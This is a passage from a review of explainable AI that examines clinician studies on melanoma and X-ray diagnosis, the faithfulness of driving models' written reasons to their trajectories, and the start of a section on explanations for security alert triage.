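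A neural network learned from these labels to detect each feature. It diagnoses a melanoma if it detects at least two melanoma features, and a nevus otherwise. It closely resembles the yes/no concept model because the features it detects determine its diagnosis.

The training also pushed the network to look in the right places. It minimised a combined penalty:

$$L = L_C + 10\,L_A$$

$L_C$ is the penalty for naming the wrong features. $L_A$ is one minus the average overlap between the network's Grad-CAM heat maps and the dermatologists' outlines, measured with a version of the Dice coefficient. After training, the heat maps were on average about 36 times as strong inside the spot as outside it, compared with 4 times for an ordinary network. Learning the experts' features did not make the network less accurate, since its balanced accuracy was 81%, compared with 80% for the ordinary network.

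The dermatologists who advised on the display disliked coloured heat maps, which covered the spot and forced them to switch between two images. The system instead draws a plain outline around the region that most influenced each feature, and shows the feature's name and whether the evidence for it is strong or weak.

This matches the vocabulary and evidence dermatologists use, but not necessarily the order in which they reason. Wang and colleagues suggest showing some doctors the features before the diagnosis, but here the two appeared together.

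### Three rounds with the same images

The 116 clinicians were 82 certified dermatologists, 33 dermatologists in training and a specialist nurse. Each diagnosed 15 images, one of them a repeat, in three rounds at least two weeks apart. In the first round they worked without AI and chose features from the list to justify each diagnosis. In the second they saw the AI's diagnosis, and in the third they saw its diagnosis and explanation. The researchers did not tell the clinicians that the images and their order stayed the same.

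| | No AI | AI's diagnosis alone | Diagnosis and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Agreement with the AI | – | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreement when the AI was wrong | – | 63.0% | 67.9% |
| Confidence in own diagnosis (1 to 10) | – | 7.52 | 7.78 |
| Trust in the AI's diagnosis (1 to 10) | – | 6.72 | 6.95 |

The AI's diagnosis raised clinicians' accuracy by about six points. Adding the explanation raised it by another 0.9 points, which could easily be chance. The AI alone scored 81% on almost the same images, so clinicians would have done even better by accepting every diagnosis.

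The agreement figures may explain why accuracy hardly changed. If the AI was right about 81 of every 100 images, clinicians must have followed its correct diagnoses about 80% of the time without explanations and 82% with them. That adds about 1.5 correct decisions per 100, but following its wrong diagnoses more often loses about 0.9. The increase in overall agreement was statistically significant, but the increase for wrong diagnoses was not, so the size of that loss is uncertain.

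The explanation always came last, so its effect can't be separated from that of seeing each spot for a third time. If practice helped, the explanation contributed less than 0.9 points, but if the clinicians had grown bored, it may have contributed more.

Accuracy also doesn't fully reflect what would have happened to patients. Clinicians could answer "melanoma", "nevus (leave in)" or "nevus (excise)", and the researchers counted both nevus answers as the same diagnosis. A clinician who mistook a melanoma for a nevus but chose to excise it was marked wrong, although a real patient would have had the cancer removed.

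The explanations tended to help more when clinicians were among those who used dermoscopy (the magnified examination) most often. Those who rarely used it were most accurate with the AI's diagnosis alone, and their accuracy fell the most when explanations were added. An explanation in expert terms may be of little use to someone who can't yet recognise the features it names.

### Confidence, trust and shared reasons

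Chanda and colleagues report that explanations increased confidence by about 12% and trust by about 18%. But the average ratings in the table rose by only about a quarter of a point, or 3% to 4%. The larger figures are probably averages of the percentage change for each image, a method that exaggerates increases. For example, if one rating rises from 2 to 4 (+100%) and another falls from 4 to 2 (−50%), the average change is +25%, even though the mean rating is still 3.

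Clinicians' trust also did not depend on how sure the AI was. Their average rating was 6.95 when the system had strong evidence for at least one feature and 6.96 when it had none. These ratings show no sign of the calibrated trust that Kaufman and Kirsh expected from matched explanations.

The researchers tested whether clinicians trust an AI more when it gives the reasons they would have given. They measured the overlap between the features each clinician had chosen in the first round and the AI's features, using only images on which the two agreed about the diagnosis. The correlation between overlap and trust was 0.09 overall. It was −0.10 for nevi and 0.23 for melanomas, where overlap would account for only about 5% of the variation in trust.

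The result for nevi may be due to one label, "melanoma simulator", which means a nevus that looks like a melanoma. One of the dermatologists who labelled the training images had applied it to most of the nevi. The network learned this habit and used the label as its most common explanation for a nevus, but many participants disagreed with it.

Clinicians' trust depended far more on whether they agreed with the AI's diagnosis than on whether they agreed with its reasons. They rated their trust at 7.55 when they agreed with the AI and 4.80 when they didn't. Air traffic controllers in the MUFASA experiment likewise accepted advice more readily when it was their own earlier solution.

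An AI may not be able to match every clinician's reasons, because clinicians' own reasons differ. When two clinicians looked at the same image, the overlap between the features they chose averaged only 0.28, on a scale where 1 means identical lists. The overlap between clinicians and the AI was about the same, at 0.27.

### The eye-tracking study

Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, repeated the comparison with 76 dermatologists and an improved AI. Each dermatologist diagnosed 16 images, half of them melanomas, first with only the AI's diagnosis and then, at least two weeks later, with its explanations as well. The study had no round without AI.

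The dermatologists' balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7%, a statistically significant increase. Over 16 images, that is less than half an additional correct answer per person. Thirty-four improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

The researchers offer several reasons why this study found an improvement when the first did not. The AI was more accurate (86.5% on test images from the same sources as its training data), dermatologists saw only its most confident explanation, and they no longer had to rate their confidence and trust. A shorter, more reliable explanation could well be more useful. But dermatologists again saw the explanations on their second look at the images, so some or all of the gain might have come from seeing the images twice.

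The improved AI's explanations are also a less reliable account of how it reached its diagnoses. The 2024 network based its diagnosis on the features it detected. The 2025 network predicts the diagnosis and the features through separate outputs, which let it learn from images that nobody had labelled with features. A feature it reports may therefore have played no part in the diagnosis, although dermatologists can still check whether the feature is in the image.

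The eye-trackers counted fixations, which are moments when the eyes rest on one point. The researchers treat a higher count as a sign of greater cognitive load, or mental effort.

| Average fixations per image | Diagnosis alone | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Dermatologist agreed with the AI | 14.2 | 16.7 |
| Dermatologist disagreed | 19.6 | 22.7 |

A fixation lasted about 0.3 seconds on average, so the explanations added about a second of looking time or less. Part of the increase probably came from having more on the screen. In a German Cancer Research Center press release (2025), the senior author said that explainable AI can help prevent fatigue. The study did not measure fatigue, and the increase in fixations is, if anything, evidence against this claim.

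Dermatologists looked at an image over a third more when they disagreed with the AI than when they agreed, whether or not it gave an explanation. That is sensible, but it offers no protection when the dermatologist and the AI make the same mistake, because then they agree.

Chanda and colleagues did not measure trust or confidence this time, and their main results do not give accuracy separately for right and wrong advice. They found no link between years of experience and benefit from explanations. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the 2024 result, because that study measured how often people used dermoscopy, not how long they had practised.

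### What happens when the AI is wrong

The melanoma AI made its own mistakes, so researchers could not control how many errors each clinician saw. Other researchers have planted errors deliberately.

Prinster and colleagues gave 220 physicians eight chest X-rays each, with advice from a supposed AI that was wrong about two of them. Most of the physicians were still in training; 132 were radiologists, and the rest worked in internal or emergency medicine. They read each X-ray before seeing the advice, which consisted of findings and a diagnosis. The researchers randomly assigned each physician one type of explanation, either boxes around the abnormal regions or a typical example of the suggested disease shown next to the patient's X-ray.

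| Correct diagnoses | Boxes | Typical example |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| AI wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

Physicians who saw boxes were significantly more accurate when the advice was right. They were slightly less accurate when it was wrong, but that difference could be chance, and about three quarters of the diagnoses made with wrong advice were incorrect in both groups. If both differences were real, boxes would improve overall accuracy with any AI that is right more than a quarter of the time.

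The boxes may have helped by discouraging physicians from checking the advice. Physicians spent about 19 seconds on the advice with boxes and 23 with examples, and with boxes they agreed with the AI's answer sooner, whether it was right or wrong. Prinster and colleagues call this "simple trust", meaning reliance without verification. They also found that, when the advice was right, boxes helped radiologists mainly when the AI reported low confidence, and other physicians mainly when it reported high confidence.

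Everyone in this experiment saw some explanation, so it can't show whether either kind is better than none. It also gives another reason not to choose explanations by asking people which they like. The doctors who tried Xie and colleagues' prototype rated comparisons with other images most helpful, but in this experiment the comparison did worse than the boxes.

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a biased model. The participants were 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. For each description of a patient with sudden respiratory failure, they judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were as causes. They assessed two patients without AI, then three with a standard model and three with a deliberately biased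 one. About half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw heat maps as explanations of the models' output.

| Change from 73.0% accuracy without AI | Prediction alone | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heat maps recovered only about two of the 11 points lost to the biased model. This gain could be chance, because their effect could plausibly be anywhere from 2.7 points of harm to 7.2 points of benefit.

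One of the biased models predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the model's heat maps highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density. The heat maps correctly showed that the model was using irrelevant information, but clinicians who saw this often failed to act on it. Some still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who didn't have it.

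Kaufman and Kirsh could reply that the heat maps failed because they marked the bones without giving a reason. A clinician would find it much easier to reject "pneumonia, because the bones look like those of someone over 80". But a matched explanation would give that reason only if its designers had included a term for bone density. A system limited to lung findings might name one of those instead and hide the bias completely. Jabbour and colleagues did not test explanations in words, and their participants were not radiologists, who might have noticed the misplaced highlights more often.

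### Explanations written by language models

Language models can turn feature scores into sentences that clinicians find easier to read. *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla, 2026) describes a study in which 63 surgeons and physicians received advice about ordering blood products before an operation. Explanations in clinician-friendly formats scored higher for acceptance, trust and usability than raw SHAP charts. These scores measure attitudes, and the melanoma results give reason not to assume that decisions improve too.

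Barbu and colleagues' experiment compared a conversational assistant with a conventional dashboard. Both used the same heart disease model and the same explanation methods. Participants found the assistant easier to start with, but liked seeing everything at once on the dashboard. Only five people took part, far too few to show which tool leads to better decisions.

To test whether written reasons improve diagnosis, researchers need to compare them with the same AI's diagnosis alone. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026) reports a randomised experiment that did this. In it, 101 radiologists made 2,020 assessments of cases with text and images. They received GPT-4's diagnosis alone, a ranked list of its five most likely diagnoses, or a diagnosis with written reasoning. The written reasoning comes closest to a colleague's explanation,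 although it may omit what influenced the model. The ranked list is harder to interpret as an explanation because it gives radiologists four extra diagnoses to consider. The researchers call the study a proof of concept.

A stricter test is to keep the advice and replace its explanation with a false one. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (2026) did this by shuffling the reasons an AI gave for its recommended insulin doses, without telling the clinicians. If clinicians decide just as well with shuffled reasons, they can't have been using the real ones to judge the dose. The study tried this on only 10 cases, which is too few to settle the question.

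Wagner and Schlippe (2026), in *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, surveyed 33 people about eight ways of explaining an AI's reading of an X-ray, including heat maps, boxes, written reports, chatbots and combinations of these. Participants preferred a box with a written report, the format most like a radiologist's explanation. They gave it 4.18 out of 5 for being understandable, compared with 2.73 for a heat map.

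Yet half of the participants trusted false AI diagnoses across all formats. Even with the box and report, 32% of their diagnoses were wrong and another 20% were partly wrong. Participants saw only one correct and one incorrect AI diagnosis in each format, so a single confusing X-ray could have changed the ranking. About 15% of participants were medical students, and few were radiologists. The survey is too small to show which format is safest, and it provides no evidence that the most popular one protects people from errors.

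### Do explanations lead to appropriate reliance?

The larger experiments differ in how well they isolate the explanation. The table includes the earlier heat-map experiment with 113 radiologists.

| Study | Did only the explanation vary? | Effect with right advice or a sound model | Effect with wrong advice or a biased model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chanda and colleagues, 2024 | No, it always came last | Followed about 2 points more often (estimate) | Followed 4.9 points more often, possibly chance |
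| Chanda and colleagues, 2025 | No, it always came last | Not given separately | Not given separately |
| Prinster and colleagues | Yes, but nobody went without one | Boxes 7.5 points more accurate than examples | Boxes 2.5 points less accurate, possibly chance |
| Jabbour and colleagues | Yes | 1.5 points more accurate | 2.3 points more accurate, possibly chance |
| Heat maps for 113 radiologists | Yes | Followed 9.7 points more often | Followed 6.9 points more often |

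A rough measure of appropriate reliance is how much more often clinicians follow right advice than wrong advice. With explanations, this gap fell from about 17 percentage points to 14 in the 2024 melanoma study and rose from 30 to 33 in the heat-map experiment. Both changes are small compared with the changes in how often clinicians followed the AI, so explanations moved them towards the AI's answer without making them much better at spotting its mistakes.

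Jabbour and colleagues' results suggest that an accurate AI can improve diagnosis, but that the benefit disappears when the AI is systematically wrong. The review *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* (2025) found that the correctness of the AI and clinicians' existing attitude towards it had more consistent effects than explanations did. Only five of the studies it covered measured clinicians' performance, decisions and attitudes together.

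Some evidence is more favourable to matching explanations to clinical reasoning. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026) reviewed 57 studies and found 11 in which clinicians' trust was in line with the AI's competence. Alignment with clinical reasoning influenced this, as did the AI's stated confidence and feedback about its performance. In one of the studies, explanations helped clinicians accept correct recommendations and reject incorrect ones. But three of the 11 also reported problems such as over-reliance, particularly when explanations were very reassuring or time was short.

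Raising trust for its own sake is therefore a poor aim. Barbu and colleagues cite a study of 223 dermatologists in which trust accounted for up to 24% of the variation in how much they relied on an AI. Both over-reliance and under-reliance appeared at the extremes of trust.

None of the experiments described here took place in real clinical work. Most used real patients' images, but no patient's treatment depended on the answers. Half of the spots in the melanoma studies were cancerous, whereas most spots dermatologists see are clearly harmless. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) came closer to practice by having physicians question simulated patients aloud, but it deliberately used difficult cases. Lebovitz and colleagues observed radiologists at work, but the AI tools in those departments did not provide explanations.

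These experiments also don't test Kaufman and Kirsh's main comparison. The melanoma studies compared matched explanations with no explanation, and Jabbour and colleagues compared heat maps with no explanation. None of these studies randomly assigned clinicians to see either a matched explanation or a heat map for the same advice and then compared how often they caught the AI's errors. Such a trial would need many more wrong AI answers than the two each physician saw in Prinster and colleagues' study, because differences in catching errors have so far been too small to distinguish from chance.

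## Autonomous driving: who the expert is and what they need explained

Kaufman and Kirsh suggested that explanations matched to human reasoning might help in autonomous driving as well as in medicine, but designers who want to try this must first decide whose reasoning to match. The people who saw the explanations in the medical experiments had medical training and a diagnosis to make, whereas a passenger in a driverless car may never have learned to drive and has no driving decision to make.

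### One braking event, six users

Suppose a driverless car is passing a parked van at 30 miles per hour when a pedestrian, half hidden by the van, steps out 25 metres ahead. The car brakes hard. At its original speed it would have reached the pedestrian in under two seconds.

| User | When they need the explanation | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger | Within a few seconds | The reason for the jolt |
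| Learner driver | After the drive, perhaps with a replay | Why to slow down before passing a van that could hide someone |
| Safety driver, who sits at the wheel of a test car ready to take over | Before the braking starts | A mark on the display showing that the car has detected the pedestrian |
| Remote assistant, who advises the car from a control centre | Once the car has stopped, perhaps within a minute | What is keeping the car from moving, and which ways round it the car has ruled out |
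| Engineer | Hours or days later | When each sensor picked up the pedestrian, and whether that detection caused the braking |
| Crash investigator | Weeks or months later | A time-stamped record of what the car detected and did |

A spoken explanation such as "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road" takes nearly three seconds at an ordinary pace. That is fast enough for a passenger but too slow to help a safety driver, who needs a display that already shows what the car has detected. If the pedestrian is missing from the display, the safety driver knows to brake. Kaufman (2025), in *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems*, makes a similar point about riders, who may worry if the display doesn't show a car they can see ahead.

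Engineers and investigators need faithfulness most. If the car had braked for the van's shadow, an explanation that cited the pedestrian would satisfy the passenger but mislead anyone trying to find the fault.

The remote assistant has most in common with a radiologist, because both are trained for the job, responsible for a decision and somewhat less pressed for time. Suppose the car stays put because it predicts that the pedestrian will cross again. An assistant who sees that prediction next to the live camera view might notice that the person is unloading the van, and correct the prediction. Matched explanations look most promising for remote assistants, but none of the driving studies described below tested them on this group.

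Kaufman argues in the same doctoral dissertation that what people need to know depends on who they are, what they want from the journey, the driving conditions and how well the car performs. The dissertation collects three studies, all about passengers or learners.

### How ordinary people explain a car's behaviour

To match a passenger's reasoning, designers need to know how ordinary people make sense of what a car does. In *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2025) showed 54 people short animations of traffic seen from above. In one of the 14 scenarios, which was similar to the half-hidden pedestrian example, a car slows at a corner because a building blocks the view, then stops for people at a crossing.

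For each animation, participants described what the car did and explained why it chose those actions to reach its goal, what had influenced it, and what changes would have made it act differently. Another 382 people then rated the explanations, but not the plain descriptions.

In the corner scenario, raters gave 4.8 out of 5 to an explanation that the car was obeying traffic laws and keeping the pedestrians safe, and 2.06 to "It just followed the directions". Across all the scenarios, the best predictor of a high rating was how much an explanation seemed to mention the car's goals or intentions. People also mentioned purposes without being asked. Of 361 plain descriptions, 138 (38%) contained phrases such as "in order to" or "to let". Whether the person explaining believed that the car was self-driving or had a human driver made no difference to the ratings.

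Asking people for a purpose did not produce better explanations than asking what had influenced the car. Both produced slightly better explanations than asking for changes to the scenario, but the comparison was unfair because the request for changes didn't ask why the car acted as it did. A counterfactual can also state a purpose, as in "if the car had not stopped, it would have hit the pedestrians". The result is therefore weak evidence against the counterfactuals that Dhar and colleagues recommend for operators.

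Explanations that cite a purpose may also misrepresent how the system made its decision. A network trained to imitate human drivers may brake for pedestrians without representing their safety as a goal. Saying it braked "to keep the pedestrian safe" would then give a good reason for braking without describing what the network computed. Gyevnar and colleagues note that systems designed to plan towards explicit goals are easier to explain in terms of purposes. Their raters judged only how good the explanations seemed and did not have to use them to predict what the car would do next.

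### When the explanation is wrong

Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024), in *What Did My Car Say?*, tested the effects of bad explanations when a car drives well. They showed 232 people videos from a driving simulator, with explanations spoken aloud and written on the dashboard. Each person saw nine scenarios in three versions, in random order. The versions differed only in the explanation.

| | Accurate | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
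|---|---|---|---|
| Example | "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road" | "Braking, a cyclist is crossing the road" | "Merging right, a cyclist is crossing the road" |
| Comfort relying on the car (0–10) | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Would rely on the car instead of taking control | 36.5% | 24.3% | 16.0% |
| Satisfaction with the explanation (0–10) | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Confidence in the car's driving (0–10) | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |

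Some of the wrong actions would have caused a crash if the car had taken them. These lowered satisfaction and confidence by almost another half point.

People reasonably lost confidence in the driving when the car's explanations were wrong, though this surprised Kaufman and colleagues because the driving had not changed. A car that reports a cyclist where there is a pedestrian may have faulty perception, and passengers have few other ways to find out. But a wrong explanation is evidence of faulty perception only if it comes from the system that controls the car. If a separate language model wrote the explanation, its mistakes would make people doubt a sound driving system, and its fluency could reassure them about a bad one.

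The study also illustrates how lay people can check some explanations more easily in driving than in medicine. Most passengers can check "a pedestrian is crossing" by looking through the windscreen, unless the pedestrian is out of their sight, whereas checking "ground glass opacity" takes training.

Every version of each scenario included an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether accurate explanations are better than none. Participants also saw the accurate version of every scenario, which probably made the errors easier to spot. They were watching videos, with nothing at stake.

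In *Predicting Trust In Autonomous Vehicles*, Kaufman, Lee and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,457 young adults and trained a model to predict how much each one trusted autonomous vehicles. The model classified 85.8% of them correctly. The risks and benefits people saw in the technology were the most useful predictors, while personality, driving style and preferred ways of thinking mattered less than expected.

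In air traffic control, researchers had some success matching advice to each controller's strategy. This survey gives little reason to match a car's explanations to the passenger's driving style, and suggests that addressing the passenger's particular worries would be more useful. The evidence is indirect because the survey measured trust in general and did not test any explanations.

### A coach modelled on racing instructors

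Kaufman's research with learners follows the radiology study most closely, because it began by recording experts. Kaufman, Costa and Kimani (2024), in *Effects of multimodal explanations for autonomous driving on driving performance, cognitive load*, built an AI coach for performance driving (driving round a racetrack as fast as possible). They studied several hours of video of two experts teaching at a California racetrack. They also interviewed two more, who thought aloud while driving a simulation of the same track. They based the coach's explanations on what these four experts said.

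The participants were 41 licensed drivers who had never driven on a racetrack. Each drove the simulated track, watched the coach drive four laps, and then drove again. The coach gave explanations on two of its laps, about eight minutes in all. The main measure was how far people strayed from the racing line, the path that lets a car take the corners fastest.

| Group | What the coach provided | Change in distance from the racing line, compared with group 1 | Mental effort after watching |
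|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (10 people) | No explanation | – | 13.1 |
| 2 (10 people) | Spoken directions | 0.3 metres closer | 14.0 |
| 3 (11 people) | Spoken directions and spoken reasons | No significant difference | 14.2 |
| 4 (10 people) | A line projected on the track and spoken reasons | 0.3 metres closer | 11.9 |

A typical direction was "Move the car to the left edge of the track". The reason was that this widens the arc of the next turn and preserves momentum.

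Groups 3 and 4 heard the same reasons. Group 3's coach was the most like a human instructor, who normally teaches by talking and sometimes pointing, but group 4's projected line seems to have worked better. Learners who heard "left edge" had to guess how far left to go. Kaufman and colleagues think guessing while also taking in the reasons overloaded group 3. The mental effort scores fit this account, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant. The researchers compared each group's progress with group 1's but did not report a direct test of group 3 against group 4.

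Giving group 2 directions without reasons limited its improvement. Its top speed rose by 9 miles per hour less than group 1's, and its acceleration also improved less. These learners may have concentrated on the racing line because the coach talked only about that. One said they couldn't generalise because they didn't know why the car had moved as it did.

Trust in the coach and in autonomous vehicles rose in all four groups, with no significant difference between them. Since group 1 received no explanations, watching the car drive well may have been enough to raise trust. Average lap times across the groups fell by 13.8 seconds, but some of that improvement probably came from practice.

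The coach's reasons came from human experts, but the software controlling the car had learned by trial and error, so the reasons did not describe how the software drove. This hardly matters to a learner as long as the advice is sound, but an engineer looking for a fault in the software would learn nothing from those reasons.

Kaufman and colleagues conclude that their results support earlier findings that favour explanations aligned with how people learn and reason. However, all three coaches that gave explanations drew on the same experts, so the experiment compared ways of presenting expert explanations and had no group that received another kind.

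### Recording instructors instead of crowd workers

Most explanations used to train driving systems don't come from driving instructors. *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles* (Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2018) introduced BDD-X, a dataset of 6,984 dashboard-camera videos totaling 77 hours. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, watched the videos and imagined they were driving instructors. They wrote down what the driver did and why, for example "The car slows down" and "because it is about to merge with the busy highway". They could pause and rewind freely.

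Kim and colleagues acknowledge that these explanations are often an observer's rationalisations rather than the driver's reasons. *X-Blocks* (2026) nevertheless describes BDD-X as a benchmark for research on driving explanations. Kaufman's experiment on explanation errors modelled its sentences on Kim and colleagues' explanations.

Pazzani and colleagues proposed recording instructors as they teach new drivers. They contrasted the explanation that a car slowed because the light was red with the advice to leave extra distance behind a "brake-happy driver". The advice is more useful to a learner because it applies to many other situations, though it came from wikiHow rather than an instructor. A passenger who wants to know why the car just braked would find the red-light explanation more useful.

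*From Spoken Thoughts to Automated Driving Commentary* (Omeiza, Anjomshoae and colleagues, 2022) analyses three hours of video of an advanced driving instructor thinking aloud as he drove round London without a pupil. He usually announced what he had observed, then what he planned to do, sometimes with the road rule behind it. Once the car was moving steadily, he made general remarks. His move from observation to plan is much like the radiologists' progression from what is visible to what it means and what to do next.

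The instructor also noticed things a crowd worker might miss. He called a parked vehicle with its lights on "live", meaning it might pull out, and said he would leave space for it. Omeiza and colleagues describe his observations using the "limit point", the farthest point to which a driver has a clear view of the road. This idea could explain why a car should slow down near the parked van before any pedestrian appears. Someone explaining the video afterwards would be more likely to mention only the pedestrian.

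His commentary was still an incomplete record of his driving, and he sometimes announced a plan while carrying it out or afterwards. The researchers also built a system that generated explanations in his style. People found its explanations of stopping and moving off clearer and more plausible than those of lane changes. A stop often has one obvious cause, such as a red light, while a lane change may depend on several vehicles and on where the driver wants to go next.

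A dataset can record experts without preserving their expertise. *Textual Explanations for Automated Commentary Driving* (2023) introduced a dataset with 9.5 hours of live commentary from a driver in London. Annotators used the commentary and their own judgement to produce structured labels. The resulting vocabulary had only 34 words, compared with 1,668 for the reasons in BDD-X. BDD-OIA, the dataset used in *Development and testing of an image transformer for explainable autonomous driving systems* (2021), is even more restrictive. It allows only 21 fixed reasons, and a label such as "Obstacle: person" cannot convey that a van might be hiding someone.

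Developers have since found ways to produce explanations in bulk. *LingoQA* (2023) describes 419,900 questions and answers about driving, some written by GPT-4. *SimLingo* (2025) fills in sentence templates with data from a driving simulator, including variables used by the algorithm that drives the simulated car. Those sentences are very different from an instructor's, but they may be closer to the real cause of the car's behaviour than an observer's guess. In 2023 Wayve, a British self-driving company, came closer to Pazzani and colleagues' proposal by training its LINGO-1 model on commentary that its expert drivers gave as they drove.

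### Driving models that write their own reasons

Recent driving models can write explanations as they drive. A vision-language-action model takes in camera images, writes a description of the scene or its reasons for acting, and produces a trajectory, the car's planned path for the next few seconds. NVIDIA's *Which autonomous driving models can explain their decisions in natural language* (2026) promotes the company's Alpamayo 1.5 model by claiming that such reasons improve safety audits and build trust.

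*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the written reasons affected the path in Alpamayo 1.5 and three other models.

1. They let the model write its reasons, such as "Stop to yield to the pedestrian in the crosswalk", and recorded its path, $a$.
2. They changed the meaning, for example to say that the way ahead was clear, and recorded the new path, $a_T$. The camera images stayed the same.
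3. They reworded the original reasons without changing the meaning and recorded that path, $a_P$.
4. They subtracted the effect of rewording from the effect of changing the meaning, where $D$ is the distance between two paths:

$$\Delta_T = D(a_T, a) - D(a_P, a)$$

For example, if reversing the reasons moves the path by 0.5 metres and rewording them moves it by 0.4, only 0.1 metres of the shift is due to the change in meaning.

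Changing the sentence's meaning had little effect compared with blanking out the cameras. This is partly reassuring for safety, since a car shouldn't hit a visible pedestrian because of one false sentence. But it also suggests that the original sentence had little to do with why the car stopped. In ORION, one of the models, the path planner receives a numerical code from the language model instead of the words.

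Manalu and colleagues also erased from the camera images any objects that a model had named as reasons, along with their shadows and reflections. They then reran the model to see whether its reasons and its path changed together. They conclude from both tests that the written reasoning is only weakly connected to the driving.

*More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) had reached a similar conclusion by training models with different information. Leaving out the written reasoning barely lowered their planning scores, while leaving out data about the car's own motion and route lowered them a great deal. As Manalu and colleagues point out, comparing separately trained models can't show whether a particular model's planned path depends on its written reasoning.

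Training a model to drive better doesn't necessarily improve the reasons it gives. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) used 200 driving samples to compare an Alpamayo model with a version that had received extra training that rewarded good driving. The extra training often improved the path even when a human judge found the reasons no better or worse than before.

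They then trained a second model, Pinocchio, to check five links in the reasoning. The description should match the images, the justification should follow from the description, the manoeuvre should follow from the justification, and the path should fit both the manoeuvre and the justification. The reasoning counts as consistent only if all five links hold. If each held 95% of the time independently, all five would hold 77% of the time ($0.95^5$). Rewarding a driving model for consistency raised its faithfulness score 4% above that of the leading existing method and 18% above that from training on path accuracy.

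Foutter and colleagues accept that a model could pass all five checks and still choose its path for other reasons. For example, a car might brake because the vehicle in front has braked, while its written reasons mention a pedestrian who is really there. Neither a passenger nor Pinocchio would detect the mismatch.

*Commit2Drive* (2026) describes monitors that flag or reject mismatches between a model's reasons and its path while the car is driving. These could prevent the kind of error that reduced confidence most in Kaufman's experiment, such as announcing a merge while braking. Passengers would then see fewer mistakes and might trust the explanations more, even if the reasons still had little influence on the driving.

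### What carries over from radiology

Marking a place and naming what is there should work at least as well in driving as in radiology. A safety driver can read a label on a half-hidden pedestrian at a glance and compare it with the road. A radiologist then interprets a finding as a sign of disease, whereas a driver uses an observation to predict what someone will do. That prediction is harder to check when it is made, but a few seconds later the driver can see whether the pedestrian stepped out. Users of a driving system could therefore learn much faster than radiologists how far to trust the system's interpretations.

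The radiologists' full sequence takes too long to present during an emergency. Designers could split it up, showing detected people and vehicles all the time, giving a short reason after a sudden manoeuvre, and saving the rest for a replay. They also have to decide when not to explain anything. *To Explain or Not to Explain* (2020) offers 1,103 video clips for studying when passengers need an explanation, but five college students supplied the labels.

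Some driving skills are difficult to convey in words. An instructor can explain why to brake before a corner much more easily than how hard to press the pedal. Learners in the racing study who had heard the coach's reasons still wanted visual help with the timing and strength of braking and acceleration. For skills like these, designers can study how experts drive as well as what they say, and convey the result on the road or through the controls.

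As in medicine, asking people which explanation they prefer won't show which is safest. Kaufman and colleagues cite a simulator study by Koo and colleagues in which drivers preferred to hear only why the car was acting, but drove more safely when they also heard what it was doing.

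## Security: explanations for analysts and baggage screeners

Kaufman and Kirsh suggested that matched explanations might help in "security" but did not say which kind. The word fits both cybersecurity analysts, who decide whether unusual activity on a computer network is an attack, and airport screeners, who decide whether an X-rayed bag contains something dangerous. Baggage screening is closer to radiology, because screeners also search images for something rare. Analysts mostly read text and numbers, and the alert itself leaves out much of the information they need to decide a case.

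### How an analyst works through an alert

A security operations centre is a team that watches an organisation's network, often around the clock. Its software collects logs (records of activity) from computers and firewalls, and raises an alert when something matches a rule or a model flags it as suspicious. *Too Much to Trust?* (Rastogi, Pant and colleagues, 2025) describes three tiers of analyst. Tier 1 does triage, quickly dismissing alerts or escalating them. Tier 2 investigates escalated alerts and looks for related events. Tier 3 hunts for attacks that raised no alert and improves the detection rules. The paper cites an average of 3,832 alerts a day per centre, of which analysts ignore 62%. At four minutes each, checking every alert would take about 255 hours a day.

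Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 from seven security operations centres about how they judge alerts. Analysts turn first to the tools they trust. They then check the logs to find out, for example, whether the activity is still going on and what was running on the server. They also rely on what they know about the organisation. One analyst investigated heavy traffic to another company before finding out that the customer had just bought it. Another customer set off an alert whenever it sold a "drop table", because that is also a command for deleting part of a database.

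Analysts call such cases benign triggers. The tool has detected what it was designed to detect, but the activity has a legitimate cause. One analyst put the share of false positives at 99%, and Alahmadi and colleagues concluded that most of these were benign triggers. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, analysed 115 million alerts from one centre and also attributed most of them to benign triggers.

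This limits how much an explanation of the detector can help. An analyst may fully understand why a rule matched and still not know whether anything is wrong.

### One login alert, explained in two ways

In an example from Rastogi and colleagues, a log entry from the machine host01 records a failed password for an invalid user, "admin", from the address 192.168.3.45. A feature-scoring method such as SHAP would give high scores to "invalid user", "admin" and the address. Those scores could reassure a developer that the detector responds to sensible parts of the entry, but an analyst can already read those words in the log.

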